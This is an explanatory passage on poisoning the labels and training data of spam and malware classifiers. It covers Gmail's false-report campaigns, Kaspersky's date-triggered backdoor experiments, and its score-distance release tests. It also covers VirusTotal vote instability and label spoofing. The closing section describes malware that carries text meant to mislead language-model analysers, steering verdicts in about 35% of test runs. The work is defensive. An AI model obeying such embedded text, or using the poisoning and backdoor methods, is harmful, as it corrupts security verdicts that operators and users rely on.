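Audits of individual samples can miss an attack in which many samples each have a slight effect. An operator can therefore also compare the retrained model with the current one before release. Google recommended this in 2018, and the security company Kaspersky later tested it by poisoning one of its own models.

### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

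Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam*, an early account from Google, that users' clicks on Gmail's "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons both supply labels and affect the sender's reputation. Bursztein reports that between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier by reporting huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam".

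False reports do more harm because honest ones are scarce. As Taylor and colleagues point out, many people never report anything, and the rest report only the filter's mistakes. Google has to infer the labels of all other mail. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies could enter the training set as legitimate mail, even before an attacker adds false reports.

Bursztein recommends that operators cap how much each user and internet address can contribute, compare each new model with the previous one, and maintain a golden set of known attacks and normal messages. Bursztein does not say which of these safeguards stopped the four campaigns, or how much damage the campaigns did.

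### Contributor caps and networks of accounts

A contributor cap can be a fixed limit on how many reports count from each user. Bursztein also suggests giving less weight to each further report from the same user. For example, if each report counts half as much as the one before, a thousand reports from one account weigh less than one report each from two people. Caps are easy to apply and don't require judging whether a report is honest.

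Caps on the number of reports per account work poorly against an attacker with many accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. By looking for clusters of accounts, their method identified 1.1 million that were probably compromised. With a cap of ten reports each, those accounts could still have submitted 11 million false labels. The method also wrongly flagged 0.17% of honest accounts, which would be 170,000 people at a provider with 100 million honest users. An operator could reasonably ignore those people's votes, but could not close their accounts.

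Some networks of this kind operate openly as businesses, such as "warm-up" services, which make a sender look trustworthy by having their customers' accounts exchange emails. One, Warmy, tells customers that it takes these emails out of the recipient's spam folder, opens them and marks them as important. A cap has little effect here because each account handles only a small share of the mail. GMass ran a warm-up network of more than 80,000 accounts but closed it in January 2023 after Google threatened to withdraw its access to Gmail's API. Google was enforcing its terms of service, which an operator can do only when it knows who runs the accounts.

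### Running two versions on the same traffic

Operators can compare a new model with the old one in several ways. In a dark launch, both models score the same live traffic, but only the old model's verdicts take effect. In an A/B test, the new model makes the decisions for a small share of users, so its mistakes affect real people, some of whom will complain. In a backtest, both models score stored traffic.

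*Building a System to Automatically Retrain and Launch Models* (Moore, 2022) describes such a process at the email security company Abnormal. The company retrained a typical model every week on two weeks of mail, with the most recent week as the holdout set. A new version had to score better than the old one on the holdout set and catch attacks that Abnormal's other models missed. It then ran in "dark mode" on live mail, where it had to catch more attacks without raising the number of false alarms. Before Abnormal automated these steps, engineers spent several hours compiling the results by hand, and for some old models nobody could tell which data they had been trained on.

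Both comparisons depend on labels. If the old model passes a message and the new one flags it, the new model has either caught an attack or raised a false alarm, and the operator needs a correct label to tell which. Analysts can check a sample of the disagreements, but an operator who relies on automatic labels may mistake damage from poisoning for an improvement. Kaspersky's experiments show how this can happen.

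### A model trained on another filter's verdicts

DeepQuarantine is a neural network that delays suspicious email. Kaspersky's other spam filters check each message first. If they pass it, DeepQuarantine either delivers it at once or holds it while Kaspersky updates the filters, which then check it again. Benkovich, Dedenok and Golubev (2020), in *DeepQuarantine for Suspicious Mail*, trained the network on 120 million messages and tested it on 40 million later ones. About 40% of each set was spam. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, was 99.8%, and recall was 82.3%. In a four-week trial on live mail, the network detected up to 30% of the spam that had previously got through.

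The network uses only technical headers, not the body of the message. Its inputs are the message's identifier, the order of the header lines and the name of the sender's mail program. Spammers find it hard to fake these details consistently.

*How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains where the labels come from. When a customer's anti-spam software scans a message, it sends the headers and its verdict to Kaspersky if the customer has agreed. That verdict becomes the label without human review.

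An attacker can exploit this arrangement because the software that assigns the label also examines the message body, while the network receives only the headers. The attacker can send obvious spam with headers that imitate a rival company's mail. The software correctly labels it spam, and the retrained network then associates the rival's headers with spam. This clean-label poisoning works much like the focused attack on SpamBayes.

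### Three attacks on the quarantine model

Nikita Benkovich, Kaspersky's head of technology research, told Kaspersky that the team wanted to know whether such an attack was possible, how many emails it would take and whether they could prevent it. The researchers added imitations of one company's headers, labelled "spam", to clean data. They did not send any emails, so the experiments don't show whether the messages would have reached the training set unnoticed.

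Securelist gives the poisoned shares as "0.1, 1.5 and 10%" but discusses results at 1% and 5%, so the researchers probably tested 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. In each experiment they put the same share of poison into the test data as into the training data, because a real attacker's messages would end up in both.

In one experiment, plain skewing, the poisoned headers resembled the company's mail. When poisoned emails made up about 5% of the training set, the retrained model had a strong tendency to quarantine the company's genuine messages. For a training set of 100 million emails, the attacker would have to send more than five million, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect. If the training set is a random sample of a larger flow, the attacker's emails must make up 5% of that flow.

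The other two experiments planted a backdoor. Some mail programs write the date and time into the message identifier, and the researchers used a chosen date as the trigger. When that date was the day of the model's release, poisoning 0.1% of the emails (100,000 out of 100 million) was enough to make the model treat the company's mail as suspicious. Plain skewing needed 50 times as many. The attacker does not need to tamper with the company's mail, because the company's own mail program will add the trigger on the chosen day. The last experiment used a date one year after release.

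| Attack | Poisoned share needed | Precision and recall | Comparison of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain skewing | About 5% | Almost unchanged | Detected |
| Trigger on release day | 0.1% | Almost unchanged | Detected |
| Trigger a year later | Not established | No sign of the attack | Missed |

The researchers tested what the poisoned models relied on by hiding parts of the headers and recording how the score changed. With the release-day trigger and 1% poison, the model relied mostly on the date, and it also quarantined more mail from other companies whose identifiers began with a date. Too much poison therefore causes more false alarms for unrelated senders, whose complaints could expose the attack. Securelist does not report results for training sets of different sizes, so it is unclear whether the backdoor needs 0.1% of the data or a roughly constant number of messages, as Souly and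 colleagues found for language models.

### What a holdout set from the live feed can reveal

Precision and recall hardly changed because the test data contained the same poison as the training data. When the poisoned model flagged an imitation message, the test counted it as a correct detection. The model's errors on the company's genuine mail lowered its scores, but there were too few to make much difference.

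In a test by Benkovich and colleagues on 40 million messages, the model caught 13.2 million of about 16 million spam messages and wrongly flagged about 26,000 legitimate ones. Suppose an attacker adds 400,000 imitation messages, all labelled spam. Suppose also that the old model flags none of them, while the poisoned model flags all of them and 10,000 genuine messages from the victim company.

| Model | Holdout set | Precision | Recall |
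|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Without poison | 99.8% | 82.3% |
| Old | With poison | 99.8% | 80.3% |
| Poisoned | With poison | 99.7% | 82.7% |

On the poisoned holdout set, the new model's recall is 2.4 points higher than the old model's. An operator who requires a new version to catch more attacks would therefore release this one, even though it blocks all 10,000 messages from a legitimate company. Removing the imitation messages from the holdout set would not expose the problem either, because precision would still be 99.7%, as the 10,000 messages are only 0.04% of the legitimate mail.

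A holdout set from the live feed can still reveal a failed training run, a software fault or a broad loss of accuracy, and it is the best available sample of the mail that the model will soon receive. It is unreliable when an attacker can influence its labels, or when the damage affects only a few senders. Splitting the data by date prevents temporal bias but does not remove the attacker's influence, because an attacker who keeps sending mail will appear in both the training and holdout sets.

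One remedy is to take the test labels from a different source. Analysts could read and label a few thousand messages from the holdout set, though in this attack they would agree that the imitation messages are spam. Breaking down the false alarms by sender would be more useful. In the example, one company would account for 10,000 of roughly 36,000 false alarms, which an engineer would notice at once. Malware detectors allow a similar breakdown by malware family.

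### How a golden set ages

A golden set avoids poisoned test data, provided that people choose its messages and outsiders cannot add to it. It can also give small senders more weight than they have in the live feed. If the set includes 20 genuine messages from each important correspondent, a model that quarantines one correspondent's mail will fail on 20 messages, however little mail that correspondent sends.

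Securelist questions how long such a set stays current, since email keeps changing. Companies switch mail programs, and spammers start to use programs that once indicated legitimate mail. After a year, a good new model may fail because it misclassifies old messages unlike any still in circulation, while a bad one may pass because the set contains no recent mail. Requiring every version to classify the whole set correctly then blocks useful updates, so engineers are tempted to relax the requirement.

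An old golden set could also miss Kaspersky's timestamp attacks. Messages collected last year carry last year's dates, so the set would not contain the release-day trigger. The poisoned model could classify every message in the set correctly and still quarantine the company's mail on release day.

Adding recent messages solves this but takes analysts' time, and each addition gives attackers an opportunity if users supply the messages or their labels. An operator can reduce the risk by having an analyst check each addition and by recording who added it. Old messages remain useful for checking that the model still catches attacks from previous years, so it makes sense to keep them and report results by year of collection.

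### Measuring how far the scores have moved

Kaspersky's researchers thought it better to compare the new model with the last stable version than to rely on a golden set. They considered running both models on the current test data, and running each on the data that was current when it was released. Neither precision nor recall changed meaningfully, so they turned to statistical tests that compare the models' scores.

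Standard tests raised an alarm even for two models trained on clean data, because with millions of messages they detect tiny differences. For example, one clean model might flag 26,400 of 24 million legitimate messages and another 28,800 of a different 24 million. No user would notice the difference between these rates, 0.11% and 0.12%. But random sampling would typically produce a gap of about 235 messages, so a gap of 2,400, about ten times as large, is highly statistically significant.

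Using fewer messages made the tests less sensitive, but the smaller samples often contained none of the victim's mail. If a company sends one in every 10,000 messages, a random sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of its mail.

The researchers therefore developed a test of their own, based on the Wasserstein distance. This measures how far one distribution of scores has to move to match another. For scores between 0 and 1, the formula is:

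*W* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> | *F*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) − *F*<sub>old</sub>(*s*) | d*s*

Here *F*(*s*) is the share of messages with a score of *s* or less. Suppose both models give the same scores to 99.5% of legitimate messages, but the new model raises the scores of the remaining 0.5%, all from one company, from 0.1 to 0.9. The curves *F*<sub>new</sub> and *F*<sub>old</sub> then differ by 0.005 between those two scores and are identical elsewhere, so the distance is 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004.

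The distance depends on how many messages move and how far. If the same messages moved only from 0.1 to 0.2, the distance would be 0.0005. The measure is therefore suitable for detecting an attack that leaves most scores alone and changes a few by a large amount. Securelist describes this pattern as a small "hump" near the high end of the distribution.

The test also uses only legitimate messages. The imitation messages are labelled "spam", so they are excluded from the sample and cannot hide the model's errors on the company's genuine mail. But in attacks like those on Gmail, a false "not spam" report puts the attacker's own mail among the legitimate messages. Retraining would lower that mail's scores and increase the distance. The distance does not show the direction of a change, however, so an engineer could mistake the increase for corrected false alarms.

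Opposite changes can also cancel out. If one company's messages move from 0.1 to 0.9 while an equal number from another company move from 0.9 to 0.1, the two distributions are identical and the distance between them is zero. Comparing the verdicts message by message would show both changes, so an operator who runs two models on the same traffic should compare individual verdicts as well as distributions.

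### Deciding how much movement is normal

A distance of 0.004 has no meaning by itself. It would also result if the new model raised every score by 0.004, which would change hardly any verdicts. Every retraining moves the scores a little, because the data is new and training involves some randomness. The operator therefore has to base the alarm level on the differences between models it believes to be clean.

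Kaspersky's researchers trained models on clean data from different periods and measured the distances between their scores. They repeated the measurement on many random samples of the scores (bootstrapping) to estimate the range of distances that ordinary retraining produces. A new model triggered an alarm if its distance from the old one exceeded that range.

For example, if the distances between clean versions lie between 0.001 and 0.002, a distance of 0.004 deserves an investigation. If they go up to 0.006, perhaps because a popular mail program changed its headers during one of the periods, an attack that produces a distance of 0.004 looks normal. Attacks on small victims are also harder to detect. In the earlier example, 10,000 of 24 million legitimate messages moved from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives a distance of only 0.0003. The test would probably miss this unless clean retrainings produced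 very similar scores.

The number of clean versions limits how precisely an operator can set the alarm. If the alarm is raised when a new distance exceeds all 19 past distances, a clean model has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a false alarm, provided that its distance comes from the same distribution as the past ones. A company that retrains weekly needs about five months to collect 19 distances and can then expect two or three false alarms a year. Resampling the scores of a few models is not a substitute for collecting distances from more periods, because it cannot reproduce changes that happened at other times.

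The comparison also assumes that the earlier versions were clean. If they were poisoned too, the range of normal distances will include the poison's effects. An attacker who adds a little poison in each round can keep the distance between consecutive versions below the alarm level. Operators should therefore also compare the new model with a much older version, even though drift makes that distance larger.

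In Kaspersky's experiments, the comparison raised no alarm for clean models and detected both attacks that took effect immediately. Securelist concludes that the method can detect most attacks of this kind in time, but it does not publish the distances, the false-alarm rate or the results for each share of poisoned data. Without these figures, it is hard to judge how small an attack the method would detect.

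### A trigger dated one year ahead

The comparison missed the attack with a trigger dated a year after release, as did every other test the researchers ran. No test on present traffic could have caught it, because such tests rely on the scores a model gives to messages. Today's mail doesn't contain next year's date, so the poisoned model gives it the same scores as a clean model would. Any measure calculated from those scores, such as precision or the Wasserstein distance, is therefore the same for both models.

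A longer dark launch or A/B test would help only if it lasted until the chosen date. The release-day attack was detectable presumably because the test sample included messages with that day's date. A test that ended the day before would have missed that attack too.

An auditor could still find the evidence in the training data by looking for messages whose identifiers contain a date long after the messages arrived. This check takes almost no effort, but only someone who has thought of dates as a possible trigger will run it. An auditor could also change the dates in today's messages to future ones and see whether the scores change. Securelist recommends auditing the data in detail for possible backdoors and testing how well the model resists them, but does not describe how to do either.

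The experiment does not show whether the attack would succeed in practice. Securelist reports no test on mail with the later date, although the release-day result suggests that the backdoor would have worked. Kaspersky also retrains the model regularly, so the backdoor might not last a year. If a company trains each version from scratch on two weeks of mail, as in Moore's example, poison sent a year ahead would be gone from the training data long before the trigger date. The attacker would have to keep sending it, or send it in the last few weeks before that date.

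A short training window thus shortens the delay an attacker can use. It doesn't reveal the trigger before its date, and it removes examples of older attacks that may return. A company that trains on several years of data keeps those examples, along with any poison among them.

### Release tests in 2025 and 2026

In recent accounts, operators describe faster retraining but say little about poisoning. Akamai, which screens requests to its customers' websites, lets customers report wrong verdicts. Zilberberg (2026) writes in *Machine Learning Operations* that these reports go directly into a "ground-truth" data set and can trigger the evaluation, tuning or retraining of a model. For some types of request, such as those that submit a username, the whole process is automatic. The system tests existing models on recent attack traffic, trains a new one if none is good enough, and deploys it if it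 performs better.

This saves time and lets the models adapt quickly, but a data set that customers can add to in real time does not offer the protection of a golden set, because an attacker who took over a customer's account could influence both the training data and the test. The risk is smaller than at Gmail because the reports come from business customers whom Akamai can identify. Zilberberg lists data validation among the platform's features but does not say what it checks. A test on attack traffic alone would also not show whether the new model blocks more legitimate visitors.

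Cloudflare, another company that protects websites and email, has separated the two sources of labels to some extent. Its *From reactive to proactive* (2026) describes using a language model to tag unwanted emails by type, then using these tags to build a training set for phishing emails that look like sales offers. Cloudflare measured the result by counting the phishing emails of this type that the filter missed and users reported. The daily average fell from 965 in the third quarter of 2025 to 769 in the fourth, a drop of about 20%, and Cloudflare reports a further large fall in early 2026.

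An attacker who fooled the language model would not automatically control the users' reports, so this check is more independent than the one in Kaspersky's experiments. But the number of reports also falls when attackers send fewer such emails or when users stop reporting them. The count also excludes false alarms, so it would not reveal an attack that sends a legitimate company's mail to quarantine.

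Errors of that kind have occurred at Microsoft, apparently without an attacker. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for businesses, misclassified legitimate Adobe emails for about 50 hours in April 2025 because they resembled spam. A day later, a model in the same service began marking mail from Gmail accounts as spam. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that Microsoft went back to the previous version of the model, which ended the problem by 1 May, about six days after it began.

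The Gmail error reached customers even though it affected one of the world's largest senders. The reports don't list the tests Microsoft had run, but a count of false alarms by sender should have shown an error of this size. Fixing the model may not be enough, because messages already in quarantine stay there until someone releases them. Paubox reports that during another wave of false quarantines in February 2026, Microsoft was still reviewing held messages and checking that it had unblocked legitimate web addresses.

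Keeping the previous version ready for use limits the damage from a bad release. After a poisoning attack, reverting to that version works only if it was not trained on the same poisoned samples. With a two-week training window and weekly retraining, consecutive versions share about half their data, so the operator may have to go back several versions and needs to know when the poisoned samples arrived to choose a clean one.

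## Tracing where a label came from: antivirus votes on VirusTotal

Many malware datasets take their labels from antivirus votes on VirusTotal but keep only the result, "malicious" or "benign". An auditor then cannot see how many engines flagged the file, whether their verdicts later changed, or which part of the file triggered the detections. These details matter because outsiders have repeatedly got antivirus engines to flag harmless files.

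### How votes become a label

VirusTotal reports how many antivirus engines flagged a file, but gives no overall verdict. In an example from *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, 34 of 72 engines flagged the file. Whoever builds the dataset then chooses a threshold, the number of engines that must flag a file for it to count as malicious. A high threshold makes the malicious labels more reliable but misses more malware.

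Researchers have usually picked the number of votes needed to label a file malicious without testing that threshold. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, reviewed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Fifty papers required only one vote, and two papers required 40. In 104 papers, the researchers never checked whether the votes had changed since they first looked them up.

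### Votes that change overnight

To find out how much the votes change, Zhu and colleagues chose 14,423 Windows files that VirusTotal first received on 31 August 2018. About half had at least one vote that day. They had 65 engines rescan the files daily for more than a year, and the engines changed their verdicts about 2.57 million times. More than two-thirds of these changes were brief reversals, in which an engine switched its verdict and typically switched back the next day. Most changes followed an update to the engine, but in 15% the engine's version and update date were the same as the day before.

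Waiting for the votes to settle did not help much. After 50 days, only 9.4% of the files had reached a point from which no engine changed its verdict again. The total number of votes was steadier than the individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. How steady the final label was therefore depended on the threshold:

| Votes needed for "malicious" | Files whose label changed during the year |
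|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45% |

With a threshold of one vote, any engine could change a file's label on its own. Labels were also unstable at a threshold of 40 or 50, because much of the malware received roughly that many votes and small fluctuations repeatedly changed its label. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning each file on three consecutive days to filter out brief reversals.

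A steady label can still be wrong. In a smaller test with 120 disguised ransomware files and 236 harmless programs, the engines raised almost no false alarms on ordinary harmless programs, but only about a quarter of the engines made no mistakes on harmless programs whose code was disguised, as some commercial software's is to protect its secrets. Zhu and colleagues found no threshold that worked well for such files.

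Later datasets show that the problem persists over years. *LAMDA* (2025), which tracks changes in VirusTotal's verdicts on Android malware, includes samples once labelled malicious that now count as benign. *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* reports that tools which combine the engines' detection names into one family label also give different results over time, and that different tools assign the same file to different families. An operator who tracks a detector's performance on each malware family could mistake such a relabelling for a change in performance.

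### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Antivirus products' errors are often not independent, so a threshold of ten votes is less strict than it sounds. *MalDICT* (2023) identified 11 products that use BitDefender's engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. If that engine mistakes a harmless file for malware, its error alone could take the file past the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues measured this overlap by comparing when each pair of engines changed their verdicts on the same file. Sixteen of the 65 engines fell into five groups with nearly identical verdict histories. In the largest group, six products including BitDefender, the average pair matched almost perfectly on 98% of the files. Many of these matches are unremarkable because about half of all the files never had more than one vote on any day, but a 98% match must also include nearly all the files that other engines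 disputed.

Shared ownership or licensed technology explains some of the groups, but one group contained Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee products, which came from three different companies. Some engines also tended to change a verdict within a week after others made the same change. Zhu and colleagues caution that this does not prove copying. Two engines might rely on the same outside blacklist and react to it at different speeds.

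A simple calculation shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose ten engines each flag 1% of harmless files, and the threshold is five votes. If their errors are independent, the probability that a harmless file gets at least five votes is

*P* = Σ<sub>*k*=5…10</sub> C(10, *k*) × 0.01<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.99<sup>10−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.000000024

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* engines from ten. This is about one in 41 million. If five of the engines use the same detection system and always vote together, the probability is about 1%, because a single error supplies all five votes. The report on the file is the same in both cases: five votes out of ten.

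An operator can correct for this by counting each group of similar engines as one vote, or at least by giving less weight to what Zhu and colleagues call "redundant votes". But the groups have to be checked regularly. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on 2,071 Android apps, ESET's engine no longer belonged to the BitDefender group. Companies also merge, change names and license different engines. An operator that stored only the total number of votes cannot regroup them later.

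### False detections planted on purpose

Kaspersky has shown publicly that an error can spread from one engine to others. Securelist's *On the way to better testing* reports that a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged the file. Kaspersky then repeated the experiment with 20 harmless files and added false detections for ten of them. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten files.

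Copying may not explain all of the 14 companies' detections. Securelist attributes some to aggressive heuristics, which are general rules for spotting suspicious files, and gives no figures for the ten files without a false detection. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), from the rival company ESET, adds that several companies flagged only one or two of the files. Researchers from both companies nevertheless agreed in Securelist's *Cascading false positives* that errors spread between vendors. They noted that the company then running VirusTotal had never endorsed using it to validate samples.

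Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files immediately. A week later, half of the products flagged them, although Dr.Web had never done so.

Unknown attackers later exploited the same weakness in secret. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus product began quarantining harmless printer software on customers' computers. Dennis Batchelder, who led the company's antimalware research, told Reuters that someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the software. Microsoft's product had learned to flag the altered copy, so it also flagged the original, which resembled it. Batchelder's team eventually found thousands of harmless files altered in the same way.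 AVG received waves of such files about four times a year for roughly four years, and Avast found altered network drivers.

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly doctoring files for more than ten years to make rivals' products raise false alarms, partly in retaliation for their copying. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation "meritless and simply false" and said it had itself been a victim of such files in 2012. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked its rivals. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and nobody has publicly established who was responsible for the doctored files.

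AVG's former technology chief said that the waves stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its detection engine. Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies had grown less willing to accept one another's verdicts without checking. An organisation that trains a detector on VirusTotal's votes without checking them takes the risk that these companies had learned to avoid.

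### Harmless apps with malicious labels

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues tested that risk in *Trust Under Siege*. In the attack, which they call label spoofing, the attacker adds an inert malicious artefact to a harmless app. Antivirus engines then flag the app, and anyone who trains a detector on their votes labels it malicious. The attacker changes the sample and that change produces the wrong label, so the attack is neither label flipping nor clean-label poisoning. Lan and colleagues believe they are the first to analyse the idea. The doctored files of 2012 and 2013 worked in much the same way, but *Trust Under Siege* measures how such files affect detectors trained on the votes.

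The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Every app received "malicious" votes, from an average of 13 of 62 engines. As a control, they repackaged 20,284 harmless apps without adding the artefact, and no engine flagged any of them. The artefact therefore caused the votes, rather than repackaging. VirusTotal deleted the 160 apps at the researchers' request.

Most of the thresholds in Zhu and colleagues' survey would have labelled a typical spoofed app malicious. A threshold of 20 would not have, but two examples that Lan and colleagues describe separately each received 22 votes. Grouping similar engines would not reliably help either, because engines from unrelated companies can all detect the same known artefact and return the same misleading result.

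Lan and colleagues simulated the effect on detectors to avoid adding more spoofed apps to public collections. They used about 40,000 Android apps, half of them malicious, and trained each detector on ten random splits. Three detectors used the Drebin features, such as permissions and network addresses. The other two, MaMaDroid and MalScan, used features based on how an app's functions call one another. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

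| Detector | No poison | 1% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, Drebin | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Linear model, Drebin | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Neural network, Drebin | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| Random forest, MalScan | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, were the most accurate model and among the least affected. With 1% poison, or 328 apps, their recall fell by 1.3 points, less than the standard deviation of 4.3 points between training runs without poison. The neural network's recall fell by 11.6 points. The 15% loss at 1% poison cited in the paper's introduction hides how much the effect depends on the model.

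The effect of poisoning also depends on the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector lost more than two points of recall with 1% poison. Poisoned detectors give some harmless apps higher scores, so keeping false alarms very rare requires a higher threshold, which misses more malware. Keeping recall at 95% instead leads to more false alarms. For the gradient-boosted trees, 1% poison raised the false-positive rate at that recall from 0.6% to 0.7%, or 1,000 more false alarms per million harmless apps.

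### Five samples against one app

A targeted attack needed far fewer samples. Lan and colleagues tried to make the detectors flag the genuine TikTok app by adding variants of it, labelled malicious, to the training data. With just five variants, or 0.015% of the training set, four of the five detectors flagged TikTok in every run at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the neural network flagged it in 80% of runs. The gradient-boosted trees, which had barely reacted to 328 spoofed apps of many kinds, were among the four that flagged it every time, yet their recall fell only from 96.6% to 96.5%.

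With the stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, five variants never worked against the gradient-boosted trees or the linear model, but they still worked against the neural network in 60% of runs and against the two random forests in 80% and 90%. The gradient-boosted trees flagged TikTok in 80% of runs with 100 variants and in all runs with 500. Even 1,000 variants never worked against the linear model. The stricter threshold protected some detectors, but it also reduced the linear model's recall from 92% to 57%.

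These results cover one target, and the variants were only lists of features, not working apps. Even so, five samples would fit under almost any contributor cap. A golden set that included TikTok would reveal the error before release, but a small developer's app is unlikely to be in any golden set.

### What a neighbour check removed and what it cost

Lan and colleagues tested one defence, Deep k-NN, a neighbour check much like Dey and Islam's for photographs. They do not report how many samples it removed or how many of those were poisoned, so the retrained detectors are the only evidence of its effect. The next table shows the attack with 100 TikTok variants at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with and without a check of 11 neighbours.

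| Detector | Attack success without check | Attack success with check | Recall without check | Recall with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, Drebin | 80% | 0% | 86.8% | 69.3% |
| Linear model, Drebin | 0% | 0% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
| Neural network, Drebin | 30% | 80% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 100% | 0% | 55.5% | 9.2% |
| Random forest, MalScan | 100% | 0% | 62.6% | 12.7% |

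The check appeared to stop the attack on three detectors, but two of these then missed about nine in ten malicious apps. For the neural network, the attack succeeded more often with the check than without it. When the threshold was set to give a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack still succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs against every detector. Only the threshold had changed, so the poison must still have been influencing the models after the check.

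The TikTok variants survived the check because they resembled one another, so a variant's nearest neighbours were mostly other variants with the same wrong label. Results were also mixed when the spoofed apps were of many different kinds, although the check should work better there because the apps' neighbours are mostly ordinary harmless apps. With 10% poison, the check raised the neural network's recall by about 20 points and lowered that of the gradient-boosted trees by about 20.

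The check also cut the recall of the gradient-boosted trees on clean data, from 88.2% to 72.6%. Checking only three neighbours reduced the loss to 2.9 points, but the targeted attack then still worked in 30% of runs. An operator cannot know in advance which months are free of poison, so it would have to accept the lower recall at every retraining.

Lan and colleagues suggest looking instead for apps that have almost the same features but conflicting labels. The artefact does not change the features their detectors use, so the detectors cannot distinguish a spoofed app from the harmless original. If both apps are in the collection, their conflicting labels are easy to find. Lan and colleagues did not test this idea, and it would not help if the original were missing.

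### What a label record should hold

Since the features do not show the artefact, an auditor has to find out how the engines reached their verdicts. For this, the label record would need each engine's vote and its date, the part of the file that triggered the vote, the submitter, later revisions and any check by an analyst. An auditor could use the spoofed apps to test how much each entry would help.

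For a typical spoofed app, 13 engines would have flagged it at upload, with detection names pointing to one malware family. Genuine known malware could produce the same entry. The detection names might still arouse suspicion, for example if the family normally attacks a different kind of system. The dates of the votes would not help here, but they would have helped with Kaspersky's false detections, where the votes rose from one to as many as 15 in ten days although the files had not changed.

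Keeping every daily vote takes a lot of space. Zhu and colleagues collected about 342 million verdicts on their 14,423 files. An operator could instead store each engine's first verdict and then only the changes. For those files, that would be about 3.5 million entries, or 1% of the total.

The most useful entry for detecting label spoofing is the part of the file that triggered the votes. Lan and colleagues describe a game that received 22 votes with the artefact and none without it. An auditor who knew that the artefact had triggered all 22 votes would treat them as one piece of evidence about one component. The main fields that *MH-1M* lists in a VirusTotal report do not include the triggering component, so the operator would have to scan components separately, which adds scans for every file it checks.

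Even this entry does not establish whether the label is correct. Criminals also add working malicious code to copies of popular apps, and the votes would then depend on one component in the same way. The auditor still has to find out whether the app ever runs that component.

Knowing the submitter would expose an attacker who uploaded hundreds of similar apps from one account, but the attacker could avoid this by using many accounts or uploading files anonymously, as the former Kaspersky employees described. The app's digital signature is harder to fake. Altering an app invalidates the developer's signature, so an operator can tell that an altered copy of TikTok did not come from TikTok's developer. This doesn't prove the copy is harmless, since malware is often a modified copy too. But the operator can keep a list of trusted signatures to prevent false alarms on the genuine app, which Lan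 and colleagues suggest for some legitimate apps.

When engines later correct their votes, the operator can find the affected samples and retrain with the new labels. With label spoofing, however, the engines may never change their votes, because they correctly detected a malicious artefact. VirusTotal deleted the files for the 160 apps, so it is unknown whether the engines would have withdrawn their votes on them.

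An analyst could establish that the artefact does nothing, and recording which component triggered the votes saves scarce analyst time. If engines flagged 100 apps because of the same component, one analyst can examine it once and then check how each app uses it. The record should include what the analyst examined, because "confirmed malicious" could mean only that the analyst recognised the same artefact the engines did.

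A cryptographic signature would protect this record from later tampering but would not make the original votes any more accurate.

### Labels written by language models

A language model that reads a program and explains its verdict could supply some of this missing detail, such as whether a suspicious component ever runs. But malware authors have kept trying to mislead such models since the failed attempt that Check Point found. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that the security group Cisco Talos has collected 84 malware samples, from four families, containing text aimed at automated analysis. The samples date from January 2025 to July 2026, so the earliest preceded the one Check Point described. At least four groups or individuals had copied the same passage into their own scripts.

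The most effective techniques steered the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This figure describes the best techniques under test conditions, and few malware samples are known to contain such text, so it doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong in practice. It is still too high for an operator to accept one model's verdict on a file that contains it without another check.

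Asking the model several times would not help much. If each of three runs had an independent 35% chance of being misled, the majority would still be wrong 28% of the time. The same model reads the same text each time, so the runs are unlikely to be independent and the real figure could be closer to 35%. A second opinion is more useful from a method that does not read the text as language, such as running the program and observing its behaviour.

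For labels of this kind, the record should also include the model's version, its instructions, the text it received from the file and the evidence it gave for its verdict. An auditor can then remove the suspicious text, repeat the analysis and see whether the verdict changes. The auditor can also use the record to find every label from a model version that later proves easy to mislead. Fetterman recommends building the tools so that a model treats any text in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.

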